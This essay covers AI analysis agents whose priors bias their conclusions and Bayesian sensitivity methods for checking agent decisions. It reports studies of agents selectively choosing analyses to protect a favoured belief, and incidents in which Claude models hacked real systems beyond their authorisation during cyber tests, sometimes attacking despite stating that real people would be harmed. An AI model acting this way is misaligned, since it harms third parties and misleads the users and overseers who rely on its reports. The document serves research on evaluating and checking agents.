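Each dataset had ten versions. Four agents (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8) analysed each version five times under each description, for a total of 1,800 runs. The agents wrote and ran their own analyses, and the instructions did not favour any conclusion. The correct answer was always yes, but Yang built the data so that some plausible analyses pointed to no. In the medical data, the misleading analyses adjusted for clinic visits and medications, which were recorded after the exposure, and this hid part of the harm.

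In all three domains, the agents said yes most often when the description fitted their prior and least often when it went against it. In medicine, GLM-5.2 said yes 88 percentage points more often about alcohol than about vaccination. The gap was 84 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, because the description had no effect on its yes-or-no answers in medicine and geopolitics and only a limited effect in elections. In its reasoning traces, it often applied a fixed analytical rule regardless of the intermediate results.

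It can be reasonable for an agent to use a prior. For example, it would be sensible to demand more evidence before concluding that a vaccine causes throat cancer than before concluding that alcohol does. But Yang points out that people often delegate an analysis to learn what the data show, without knowing what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the user and the agent both start with odds of 1 to 100 that the vaccine is harmful, and the data favour a harmful effect by 50 to 1. Both should end at odds of 1 to 2. If the agent reports only that it found no effect, and the user takes this as a summary of the data, the user becomes more confident that the vaccine is harmless when the data should have made them much less confident.

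The descriptions may have changed the agents' losses (how bad they treated each error as being) as well as their priors. A false report that a vaccine causes cancer could do more damage than a false report about alcohol, so a model might require stronger evidence for the vaccine claim even if it assigned both claims the same probability. Across the twelve combinations of agent and domain, Yang found that conclusions shifted more where prior beliefs differed more. This supports priors as the explanation but does not rule out a difference in losses.

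### Using a prior or protecting it

A prior can influence a conclusion legitimately, through Bayes' rule, or it can bias the analysis itself. Yang calls this bias motivated reasoning, which means searching for, using or interpreting evidence selectively to reach the favoured conclusion. Both kinds of influence can lead to the same answer, so Yang looked at the steps the agents took.

The test uses a further medical dataset, with another 600 runs, in which the exposure is harmless but the mistaken adjustment makes it look harmful. An agent might honestly think that studies of vaccines should adjust for later clinic visits and studies of alcohol should not. It would then adjust for vaccines but not for alcohol in both datasets. An agent protecting its prior would adjust for vaccines when doing so hid harm, and for alcohol when doing so made it look harmful.

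| Share of runs preferring the mistaken adjustment | Harmful exposure, called alcohol | Harmful exposure, called vaccination | Harmless exposure, called alcohol | Harmless exposure, called vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and, more weakly, Gemini 3.5 Flash show the reversal that motivated reasoning predicts. Claude Opus 4.8 made the mistake very often when doing so hid harm from vaccination, but never preferred it in the harmless data. The agents also differed in how long they kept working after fitting the correct model. When that model showed harm, Claude ran an average of 4.48 more commands for vaccination and 1.08 for alcohol. In the harmless data the order reversed for three of the agents, but Claude's difference was tiny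 (1.65 for alcohol and 1.52 for vaccination).

Yang calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. Checking a surprising result more carefully is reasonable, because surprising results are more often errors. An analyst unsure which adjustment was correct could also take a surprising estimate as a sign that the other adjustment was better, and this would produce the same reversal. However, the agents had little reason to be unsure, since the data dictionary listed the visits and medications as recorded during follow-up.

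The mistaken adjustment explains only part of the effect. Gemini preferred it in 8% of the vaccination runs on the harmful data, far too few to account for a 70-point gap. On the harmless data, Claude never preferred the adjustment, and its average odds ratios were nearly identical under all three descriptions, yet it answered yes in 24% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs. The prior seems to have entered at the end, when the agent turned an estimate into a yes or a no, so a reviewer who checked only the statistics would have missed it.

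A more consistent agent can still be less accurate. On the harmless data, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly answered yes in 26% of the vaccination runs, 40% of the exposure X runs and 32% of the alcohol runs. Claude's figures were 0%, 12% and 24%, so the labels affected Claude more, but it was wrong less often.

Clearer instructions narrowed GLM-5.2's gap between alcohol and vaccination. The gap fell from 88 to 72 points when Yang told the model to estimate the total causal effect of the exposure, and to 54 when the materials also labelled the visits and medications as post-exposure measures. Meanwhile, the gap between the odds ratios it reported fell from about 0.41 to 0.15. The estimates converged proportionally more than the conclusions, which again suggests that much of the remaining effect arose at the last step.

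The data were synthetic, and each agent worked through a single session without guidance. A knowledgeable user who questioned the agent's choices might have caught some of the errors.

### Giving agents a belief

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told the agents what to believe and kept the description the same, whereas Yang changed only the description. On each of four scientific questions, they gave one group of 20 agents a short paragraph stating one view and another group the opposing view. All the agents had the same data and an instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each ran ten rounds of ten statistical models and then chose one of the 100 for its final report.

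One question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 0.020. Among 42 human research teams who had analysed the same survey, the two camps differed by 0.028. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that no real relationship remained, the agents still differed by 0.008.

The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as each agent chose what to try next, and the choice of a final model increased the difference. In one case, two agents saw almost the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and began adjusting for them.

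Very little of this was visible in the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of them, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The belief had affected which of many acceptable analyses the agent reported, so checking each report for errors could not reveal its effect.

Assigning beliefs to a model lets a checker choose which belief to vary, whereas relabelling the data depends on what the model already believes. But a model that is told it holds a view may also start to argue for that view, so its answers under different assigned beliefs may differ more than they would from a difference in priors alone.

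Miao and colleagues also propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is, called the m-value. Let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a pool of acceptable analyses of the same data. For a reported result t,

m = 2 min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}

The pool contained 4,392 analyses by agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral instructions, and 71% of the analyses gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis affected the estimate more than sampling error did. If the human teams' results had been typical of the pool, 5% of them would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did.

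A low m-value is a reason to ask why an agent chose an unusual analysis, but it does not show that the analysis was wrong. GLM-5.2 preferred the mistaken adjustment in 72% of its runs on the harmful vaccination data, so the correct estimate would look unusual in a pool made from those runs. Whoever chooses the composition of the pool is choosing a kind of prior over analyses.

A checker also cannot rely on an agent's own account of its choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a method for extracting decision points from both the code and the written explanations in a collection of agents' analyses, and reports measurable gaps between the two.

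### When the stated belief does not drive the decision

In these experiments, changing a belief or a label changed the conclusion. But several incidents in 2026 raised the possibility that an agent might give a belief as the reason for an action it would have taken anyway.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first accepted this belief as the explanation for its behaviour. On that explanation, the fault would have been in the prior, because the instructions had given the model a strong initial belief that the evidence did not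 overcome.

Anthropic tested this by going back to points in the record, editing the evidence and letting the model continue. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

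A different belief mattered for Claude Opus 4.7. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A test that varied only whether the target was real would have missed this effect.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026, during a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers did not yet know how far the agent had believed it was in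 a fictional test.

AISI then replayed the scenario in a simulated copy. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower the rate of attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, and they found similar results in models from other companies.

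Suppose an agent gains 1 by continuing with its task and loses H if the people affected turn out to be real. The rule for other lopsided stakes applies here too, so the agent should stop once the probability that they are real reaches 1/(1 + H), which is 1% for H = 99 but about 95% for H = 0.05. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 hardly reacted to stronger evidence and stopped only when there was no room for doubt, which is more like the behavior of an agent with a small H. For such an agent, a better prior about whether it is in a simulation would not be enough.

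AISI's replay is harder to interpret because the model may not have believed what it was told, which could explain why the attack rate stayed the same. The replay was a simulation, so such disbelief would have been correct. The model's answers to direct questions count against this explanation, although what it says when questioned may differ from what it believes while working on the task. The replay is good evidence that the model's stated belief did not reliably predict its actions, but weaker evidence that the belief had no effect.

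A sensitivity check on this belief alone would have classed the attacks as robust, because varying the belief did not change the decision. The check finds decisions that depend on a questionable prior, but someone still has to ask whether a decision that passes is acceptable under the designer's beliefs and losses.

### A procedure for testing an agent

The software agent can serve to show how these methods fit together.

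1. **Elicit the belief.** Ask fresh copies of the agent for the outage rate with no record, and then after hypothetical clean records of several lengths. Vary the wording and check that the answers fit together. Write down the designer's own estimate separately.

2. **Hold the evidence fixed.** Give every copy the same record of 50 clean changes, with the same tools and payoffs. State clearly what it has to decide, so that confusion about the task does not look like an effect of the prior.

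3. **Vary the belief.** Tell some copies that 200 comparable changes elsewhere caused one outage, and others that they caused four. An agent that takes this as its prior should have a posterior mean of 0.4% in the first case and 1.6% in the second, on either side of the 1% threshold. Which beliefs to try in a full check depends on which priors are defensible.

4. **Compare the decisions.** Run each version many times, and ask separate copies for their estimates to see whether the belief actually changed. If an agent acts in about 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, it takes roughly 165 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

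| Stated estimate | Decision | What the checker should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Treat the decision as sensitive to this belief and test it against the full set of defensible priors |
| Changes | Stays the same | See whether the estimate crossed 1%; if it did, find out how much weight the agent gives to outages |
| Stays the same | Changes | Look for other effects of the wording, and treat the stated estimates with suspicion |
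| Stays the same | Stays the same | Try a stronger way of changing the belief before drawing any conclusion |

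## Choosing the set of priors to test

A checker who has found the agent's prior still has to decide which other priors to compare it with. In the software example, suppose 200 comparable changes elsewhere caused one outage, so the agent's base prior is Beta(1, 199). After 50 clean changes of its own, its posterior mean for the outage probability is 1/250, or 0.4%, so it should act. Whether that decision counts as robust depends on which priors the checker includes in the class Γ.

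Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, lists Berger's four criteria for a good class of priors. The class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real doubt about the prior, and extensible to problems with many unknowns. Ruggeri, in *Bayesian Robustness*, adds that it should leave out unreasonable priors. It is hard to meet all of these criteria at once. Ruggeri complains that mathematical convenience has shaped many standard classes, and that the posterior range is often easy to compute for useless classes but hard for meaningful ones.

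Pericchi also distinguishes a class of reasonable priors, each of which a sensible person could hold, from a reasonable class of priors, which only has to make sense as a whole and may include absurd members. A check on an agent needs a class of reasonable priors, because a reviewer who receives a flagged decision will want to see a believable prior that reverses it.

### Matching a few features

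People can usually state only a few things about their prior, such as its median and quartiles, and quite different priors can share these features. In a 1985 example of Berger's, which Ruggeri reproduces, a measurement x equals an unknown quantity θ plus normal noise with variance 1. An expert thinks that θ has median 0 and quartiles -1 and 1, and that its density is symmetric with a single peak. A normal prior with variance 2.19 fits this description, and so does a Cauchy prior, which has much heavier tails.

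| Observation x | Posterior mean, normal prior | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| 4.5 | 3.09 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 6.87 | 9.80 |

The two priors give nearly the same posterior mean for small observations, but at an observation of 4.5 the means are one unit apart. The normal prior always shrinks the estimate toward 0 by the same fraction, while the Cauchy prior has little influence when the observation is far from 0. This happens because the priors have different tails. The probability that θ exceeds 4.5 is about 0.1% under the normal prior and about 7% under the Cauchy prior. The expert said nothing about values that extreme, and few people could do so reliably.

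An agent's most consequential decisions often follow surprising observations, which is when the tails of the prior matter. A checker who matched the median and quartiles but tried only normal priors would miss this sensitivity to the tails.

### The main classes

The simplest class is a parametric family, Γ = {p(θ; ω) : ω ∈ Ω}, in which the checker varies the parameters ω of a standard distribution. For the outage rate, Γ could contain every beta prior with a mean between 0.5% and 2% and a strength (a + b) between 10 and 200. After 50 clean changes, the posterior mean would range from 0.08% to 1.6%, so the decision would be fragile. Such classes are easy to explain and compute with, but all their members have similar shapes. For example, a family of normal priors never contains a Cauchy prior, however wide its range of variances.

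A quantile class fixes or bounds the probability of certain intervals and leaves the rest free:

Γ = {π : αᵢ ≤ π(Aᵢ) ≤ βᵢ, i = 1, ..., m}

Fixing only the probabilities of intervals suits the way people express opinions, but it admits what Pericchi calls "very wild priors", such as ones that put all of an interval's probability on a single point. Ruggeri describes a calculation by Berger and Anthony O'Hagan in which the base prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and the observation is 1.5. The base prior gives a 39% posterior probability that θ lies between 0 and 1. Among all priors with the same probabilities on six intervals, that posterior probability ranges from 21% to 60%. Requiring the priors to be unimodal as well, meaning that the density has one peak, narrows the range by two thirds, to between 32% and 45%.

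A moment class instead fixes the prior averages of chosen functions hᵢ(θ), Γ = {π : ∫hᵢ(θ) dπ(θ) = aᵢ}. Taking h(θ) = θ fixes the prior mean, which can be enough to settle a decision. A clean record is more probable under low outage rates than under high ones, so it cannot raise the estimated outage rate. If the prior mean is 0.5%, the posterior mean after 50 clean changes is at most 0.5%, and the agent should act under every prior with that mean.

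The ε-contamination class represents doubt about a base prior π₀ by mixing in something else:

Γ = {(1 - ε)π₀ + εq : q ∈ Q}

Here ε is the probability that the base prior is wrong, and Q is the set of distributions, called contaminants, that might replace it. Peter Huber first used such mixtures to model outliers in data. Q may contain every distribution or only those of a certain shape. Ruggeri reports N. D. Shyamalkumar's results for a standard normal base prior, normal noise with variance 1 and ε = 0.1.

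| Observation | Posterior mean, base prior | Range, any contaminant | Range, symmetric unimodal contaminants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 to 1.45 | 0.97 to 1.12 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.85 to 4.48 | 1.96 to 3.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.61 to 8.48 | 2.87 to 5.87 |

With arbitrary contaminants, an observation of 6 can lead to an estimate of 8.48, which is further from the centre of the prior than the observation is. This requires a contaminant concentrated in a particular place, and Ruggeri counts the class of arbitrary contaminants among the useless ones. The unimodal class keeps the estimate below 6. Both classes give a wider range of estimates as the observation moves away from the base prior. This is useful when checking an agent, because a wide range is then also a sign that the agent's prior conflicts with its data.

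A density-ratio class, which Lorraine DeRobertis and John Hartigan proposed in 1981, puts a floor and a ceiling on the density:

Γ = {π : L(θ) ≤ c π(θ) ≤ U(θ) for some c > 0}

If L is the base density and U is k times as high, the odds between any two values of θ can differ from the base odds by at most a factor of k. Data multiply L and U by the same likelihood, so the posterior odds also stay within a factor of k of the base posterior odds. With k = 4, the highest posterior mean for the outage rate is about 0.64%, and k would have to be nearly 20 to bring it to 1%. Pericchi warns that L and U can be very hard to assess. As one option, he and Peter Walley suggest using a carefully assessed prior as L and a vague default prior as U, scaled so that the two touch at L's peak.

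A divergence neighbourhood contains every prior within some distance of the base prior. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, describe the version that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

Γ = {π : ∫ log(dπ/dπ₀) dπ ≤ λ}

This class is flexible, and constraints on moments are easy to add. But the divergence is not symmetric, so the choice of base prior matters. The divergence of the Cauchy prior from the normal prior is infinite, so no neighbourhood of the normal contains the Cauchy, however large λ is. A radius of about 0.19 around the Cauchy is enough to include the normal. Density-ratio classes have the same limitation. A checker who is worried about tails should start from a heavy-tailed base prior or use contamination.

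The same nominal error can allow very different ranges of probability in different classes of priors. Suppose the base prior gives an event a probability of 1% and the checker allows an error of 10%. Total variation distance limits the change in every probability to 10 percentage points, so the event's probability can be anywhere from 0 to 11%. Under ε-contamination, the range is 0.9% to 10.9%. Ruggeri also considers a class that limits the change to 10% of the event's probability or of its complement's, whichever is smaller, which allows only 0.9% to 1.1%. If an agent's decision depends on whether the probability is above 1%, the choice of class could matter more than the choice of 10%.

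Most of these classes become harder to use with many unknowns. In *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, Bose found that results for symmetric, unimodal density-ratio classes did not generalise well to several parameters. Bose instead built priors as mixtures of simple distributions, such as uniform distributions over boxes or spheres, but it is hard to turn what people know into a suitable class of mixtures. Another option is to fix the prior for each unknown separately and let the dependence between them vary. For example, an engineer might know roughly how often a database fails and how often its backup fails, but have little idea how often they fail together.

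### Quantities the data cannot identify

With a monitor that detects only an unknown fraction d of outages, the log reveals the rate of recorded outages, φ = θd, but not the true rate θ. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, constructed a class for this situation. The analyst keeps one prior for φ, which data can correct, and combines it with every possible conditional prior for θ given φ:

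Γ = {π(θ | φ) π(φ) : π(θ | φ) puts all its probability on S(φ)}

The identified set S(φ) contains the values of θ that are compatible with φ. Giacomini and colleagues explain that the posterior mean of θ then ranges from the posterior mean of the lowest value in S(φ) to the posterior mean of the highest. As data accumulate, this range converges to the true identified set. Under a single prior, the posterior mean would converge to one point inside that set, and the prior alone would determine which point.

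Suppose the rate of recorded outages, φ, has a Beta(1, 199) prior, so its posterior mean is 0.4% after 50 clean entries. If the checker knows nothing about d, the posterior mean of θ can be anything from 0.4% to 100%. If the monitor catches at least half of all outages, θ is at most 2φ, so its posterior mean is between 0.4% and 0.8%, and the agent should act under every prior in the class. If the monitor might catch fewer than 40%, some priors in the class no longer support acting. People who disagree about the priors can therefore focus on what share of outages the monitor catches, which an engineer could estimate by deliberately causing some harmless ones.

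Allowing every conditional prior can be excessive, because some put all their probability on the most extreme value in the identified set. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) propose allowing only those within a Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of a benchmark conditional prior. One of their examples is the effect of wages on the supply of labour. Two economists had used earlier studies to put a 90% probability on an elasticity between 0.1 and 2.2. A researcher might trust that evidence but not the exact prior distribution chosen to represent it.

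Few people have an opinion about the right value of λ, so one recommendation is to ask them for a range of prior means and calculate the radius from that range. The same method works for other priors. If the base prior is Beta(1, 199), which has a mean of 0.5%, a checker who thinks the mean could be as high as 1% needs a radius of about 0.3.

### Brittleness

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) showed how badly a sensitivity analysis can turn out when the class of priors is loosely defined. They consider continuous data that instruments record to a finite precision δ. The unknown is the whole distribution that generates the data, so a prior is a distribution over distributions.

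Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018) prove two main theorems in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*. The first concerns a class that fixes the prior for a finite number of features, such as the first k moments of the unknown distribution, and leaves everything else free. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior range across this class covers every value the quantity of interest could take. For example, if that quantity is the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, its lowest and highest posterior estimates approach 0 and 1 as the measurements become more precise, however many moments the class fixes. The second theorem concerns models within a small distance of a base model, in total variation or a related metric. It requires only that the base model gives vanishing probability to ever smaller intervals, which most continuous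 models do. With precise enough measurements, the posterior range then covers every value that the base prior allowed. Both results hold for any number of observations.

The software example shows a simple version of the mechanism. The class of all priors with a mean of 0.5% settled the decision after a clean record, but suppose one of the 50 changes had caused an outage. One prior in the class puts 99% of its probability on an outage rate of exactly zero and 1% on a rate of 50%. The outage rules out a rate of zero, so the posterior mean jumps to 50%. Other priors in the class give posterior means almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. But a 50% rate is very unlikely to produce only one outage in 50 changes, so the prior that led to the 50% estimate gave the record a probability of less than one in a quadrillion, compared with 16% under the base prior.

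Owhadi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a single observation at 0.5. They take a family of distributions with a parameter between 0 and 1, then make values very close to 0.5 almost impossible unless the parameter is above 0.999. This gap is so narrow that the original and altered models are nearly identical in total variation. But the observation falls in the gap, so under the altered model the parameter is almost certainly above 0.999, and the estimate of the mean goes from one half to nearly 1. An analyst could also cut the gap to push the estimate close to 0.

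Such a prior seems to have been designed after seeing the data, so one could object that nobody would hold it. Owhadi and colleagues reply that in sensitivity analysis, the analyst holds the data fixed and looks for the prior in the class that changes the answer most. They also argue that a rule against priors that depend "too much" on the data would be circular if the only test of "too much" was that the answer changed a lot.

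They also tested excluding priors that make the data very improbable, and concluded that robustness and the capacity to learn work against each other. They required every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value, and estimated the chance that an observation exceeds 0.75. Before any data, the highest estimate in their class of priors was 0.5. With α = 1, every distribution predicts the data equally well, so the analyst learns nothing and the estimate stays the same. With α = 2 the highest posterior estimate is 0.8, and with α = 10 it is 0.99. If the limit applies to each observation separately, the possible discrepancy compounds, so even a factor of 1.1 per observation allows an estimate as high as 0.87 after 10 observations and above 0.999 after 50.

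The theorems need very fine measurements, though. When the class fixes the first k moments, the highest posterior mean in one of their examples is at least

1 - 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

For this bound to reach 0.9, δ must be about 10⁻⁶ if k = 1 and about 10⁻²³ if k = 5. The range may also be wide at coarser precision, but the bound does not prove it. Owhadi and colleagues note that at a fixed precision the brittleness need not persist once the class fixes enough moments.

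In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, a 2015 blog post that updates the paper of the same name, Owhadi and Scovel treated the data as random rather than fixed. They asked how much a small change in the prior alters the distribution of posteriors as the amount of data grows. The results were again negative. Suppose a prior gives no probability to distributions near the true one. Mixing in a tiny weight on the truth barely changes the prior, but with enough data the posterior from the mixture converges on the truth, while the posterior from the original prior never does.

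In the comments below the post, David Rohde suggested dividing the range of outcomes into a few bins and bounding the probabilities of all possible events, instead of fixing moments. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this gives robustness if the bins are coarse enough, but said it reduces the ability to converge on the truth. Christian Hennig, a statistician, thought the result about mixtures unremarkable, because nobody should use a prior that excludes a serious candidate for the truth. Owhadi and Scovel accepted this for well-specified models with a bounded set of parameters, but replied that if the model is wrong, even a smooth and sensible prior excludes the truth. They were also concerned that small errors might grow in systems that update repeatedly, using an approximate posterior as the next prior. Many agents would update this way. They advised preferring coarse models to elaborate ones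 when information is limited.

Hennig's reply seems right about the most extreme examples. A checker can act on it by reporting, next to each prior that reverses a decision, how probable that prior made the data. A reviewer can quickly dismiss a prior that gave the data one chance in a quadrillion. Intermediate cases are harder, since a factor of 2 was enough to move an estimate from 0.5 to 0.8. The theorems rule out defining "defensible" as closeness in total variation or agreement on a few moments. A density-ratio class over a fixed set of hypotheses avoids this problem, because no amount of data can push the posterior odds beyond the factor k.

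### Is the class arbitrary too?

If the choice of a prior is arbitrary, the choice of a class of priors may seem equally arbitrary. Testing several classes would require choosing those classes, and so on. This regress has no logical end, but the choices can become easier to agree on with each step.

One answer is to report results for a series of nested classes of priors. The table shows these results for the software decision after 50 clean changes, with Beta(1, 199) as the base prior. The restricted contaminants have densities that never increase with the outage rate.

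| Weight on the contaminant (ε) | Highest posterior mean, any contaminant | Highest posterior mean, restricted contaminants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 0.48% | 0.45% |
| 25% | 0.62% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 0.96% | 0.76% |
| 60% | 1.16% | 0.87% |

The analyst can also report the breakdown point, the smallest departure from the base prior at which the preferred action changes. In this example, the breakdown point is a weight of about 52% on an arbitrary contaminant, or 70% on a restricted one. If the agent had started from the Jeffreys prior, a weight of 0.4% would have been enough to change the action. People who disagree about whether ε should be 5% or 20% can still agree that the decision based on the original prior is robust and the one based on the Jeffreys prior is not.

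Using the breakdown point still requires judgement. It depends on the base prior and the kind of departure, and figures from different classes are not comparable. For example, the 52% for contamination and the factor of nearly 20 for density ratios describe the same decision. Someone also has to decide how large a breakdown point is large enough, preferably before seeing the result, since otherwise they could choose a class that gives the answer they want.

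If the range is too wide to settle the decision, Ruggeri recommends asking the experts for more detail or collecting more data. In one of Ruggeri's examples, a company wants to estimate its accident rate per worker, but the experts have supplied only the quartiles of their prior, so the posterior mean for 1988 could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.58. A sensitivity calculation showed which of the four quartile intervals contributed most to the spread. Splitting that interval in two, with one further judgement about how to divide its probability, narrowed the range to between 0.15 and 0.24. If no more information is available, Ruggeri suggests reporting the range together with the estimate.

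### Agents with a universal prior

The choice of class is hardest for an agent with a universal prior, such as AIXI. Its prior depends on a choice of universal machine, but testing the universal priors of all such machines would settle almost nothing. Suppose the agent has seen n clean changes. The hypothesis "n clean changes and then an outage" is computable, so some universal prior gives it a weight of 99%. The hypothesis predicted the record perfectly, so its weight cannot have fallen, and an agent with that prior expects the next change to cause an outage. This is true for any n, however large.

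That is compatible with the theorem that any two universal priors eventually make nearly the same predictions. The amount of data needed depends on the pair, so after any given amount there is still some prior that the data have not corrected. A sensitivity analysis looks for the worst prior after the data have arrived, so it always finds one of these. Pericchi notes the same problem with the class of all distributions in ordinary statistics, where the posterior probability of an event usually ranges from 0 to 1.

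The checker could limit the class to machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, with a program of at most c bits. Apart from a common rescaling, each environment's weight then changes by at most a factor of 2^c, so the odds between any two change by at most a factor of 2^(2c). This is a kind of density-ratio class. Even c = 10 allows the odds to change by a factor of about a million. The punishment hypothesis that kept an agent on its old policy needed a weight of about 2.4%, and c = 10 could be enough to raise a hypothesis to that weight from about one in 40 million.

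A more practical approach is to vary only the hypotheses on which the decision depends. For an agent that never departs from its current policy, the checker could ask how much weight the agent must put on the hypothesis that departing is punished permanently before staying is the better choice, and whether anything supports that much weight. This class of priors has one dimension, the weight on that hypothesis, and people can understand it without an opinion about universal machines. But the checker has to think of the right hypothesis, whereas a universal prior covers every computable one.

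## Computing how far the answer can move

Once the class of priors is fixed, the checker solves an optimisation problem to find the two ends of the posterior range. Statisticians call this global sensitivity analysis, while local methods cover only very small changes to the prior. For many infinite classes of priors, the search reduces to a calculation that can be done in a spreadsheet.

### Searching over one number

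Suppose the software agent started from the Jeffreys prior and has seen 50 clean changes. The checker allows for ε-contamination with ε = 0.1 and puts no restriction on the contaminant. The calculation needs three ingredients:

- the likelihood of the record, L(θ) = (1 - θ)^50
- the probability that the base prior gave the record, m₀ = 0.0796 (for the Jeffreys prior and n clean changes, this equals the chance of exactly n heads in 2n coin tosses)
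- the posterior mean under the base prior, ρ₀ = 0.5/51 = 0.98%

If the contaminant puts all its probability on a single outage rate t, the posterior mean is

ρ(t) = [(1 - ε) m₀ρ₀ + ε t L(t)] / [(1 - ε) m₀ + ε L(t)]

Any other contaminant is a mixture of such point masses. The numerator and denominator of the resulting posterior mean are averages of the ones above, so the posterior mean is a weighted average of the values ρ(t) and cannot lie outside their range. The largest and smallest posterior means therefore occur at point masses, and the checker only has to vary t between 0 and 1.

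| Outage rate t of the contaminant | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41% |
| 1% | 0.99% |
| 2% | 1.32% |
| 3.4% | 1.46% |
| 5% | 1.37% |
| 10% | 1.04% |
| 50% | 0.98% |

The posterior mean ranges from 0.41% to 1.46%, so it can fall on either side of the 1% threshold. The worst contaminant has a moderate outage rate because a much higher one, such as 50%, would almost never produce 50 clean changes and so would get almost no posterior weight.

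A similar shortcut works for some restricted contaminants. *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) covers ranges of posterior probabilities when the contaminated prior must have a single peak, and *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) covers posterior means and variances for contaminants with a single peak. If the location of the peak is fixed, every such contaminant is a mixture of uniform distributions with one end at the peak, so the checker varies only the other end. In the software example, contaminants whose density never increases with the outage rate are mixtures of uniform distributions from 0 to z. The worst has z at about 7% and gives a posterior mean of 1.19%, so the decision still fails the check when point masses are excluded.

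### Turning a ratio into linear problems

Other classes need a more general method. The difficulty is that a posterior mean is a ratio of two integrals, and changing the prior changes both. Linearisation, which Michael Lavine, Larry Wasserman and Robert Wolpert set out in 1993, avoids the ratio by starting from a guess λ. The posterior mean exceeds λ exactly when

∫ (θ - λ) L(θ) π(θ) dθ > 0

This integral is linear in the prior π, so it is much easier to maximise over Γ. The top of the posterior range is above λ if the maximum is positive and below λ if it is negative, so the checker adjusts λ until the maximum is zero. *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures* (Sivaganesan, 1996) applies the same equation to contamination classes.

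A quick way to adjust λ is to replace it with the posterior mean under the prior that maximised the integral. In the software example, λ starts at 0.98%, which puts the maximising contaminant at t = 2.92% and gives a posterior mean of 1.45%. Setting λ to 1.45% moves the contaminant to 3.38% and the posterior mean to 1.46%, where it stays.

For a quantile class, each linear problem splits into one small search per interval. Suppose an engineer gives a 70% probability to outage rates up to 0.5%, 25% to rates between 0.5% and 2%, and 5% to anything higher. The worst prior puts all of each interval's probability at the point in that interval where (θ - λ)L(θ) is largest. These points are 0.5%, 2% and 2.7%, and the highest posterior mean is 0.75%. The lowest is 0.11%. The agent should therefore act under every prior that fits the engineer's three probabilities.

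Betrò, Bodini and Guglielmi (2006), in *Generalized moment theory and Bayesian robustness analysis for hierarchical mixture models*, use a different transformation for classes defined by bounds on prior averages, which include moment and quantile classes. They divide each prior by the probability it gave to the data. The posterior mean and the constraints are then linear in the rescaled prior. If the posterior mean has a maximum under m constraints, some prior concentrated on at most m + 1 points attains it. The prior with 99% at zero and 1% at an outage rate of 50%, which made the fixed-mean class look brittle after one outage, has this form, with one constraint and two points.

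Their approach also provides a way to prove an upper bound. If the constraints say that the prior average of each fᵢ(θ) is at most aᵢ, the checker looks for a number β₀ and non-negative numbers βᵢ such that, at every θ,

β₀L(θ) + Σ βᵢ(fᵢ(θ) - aᵢ) ≥ θL(θ)

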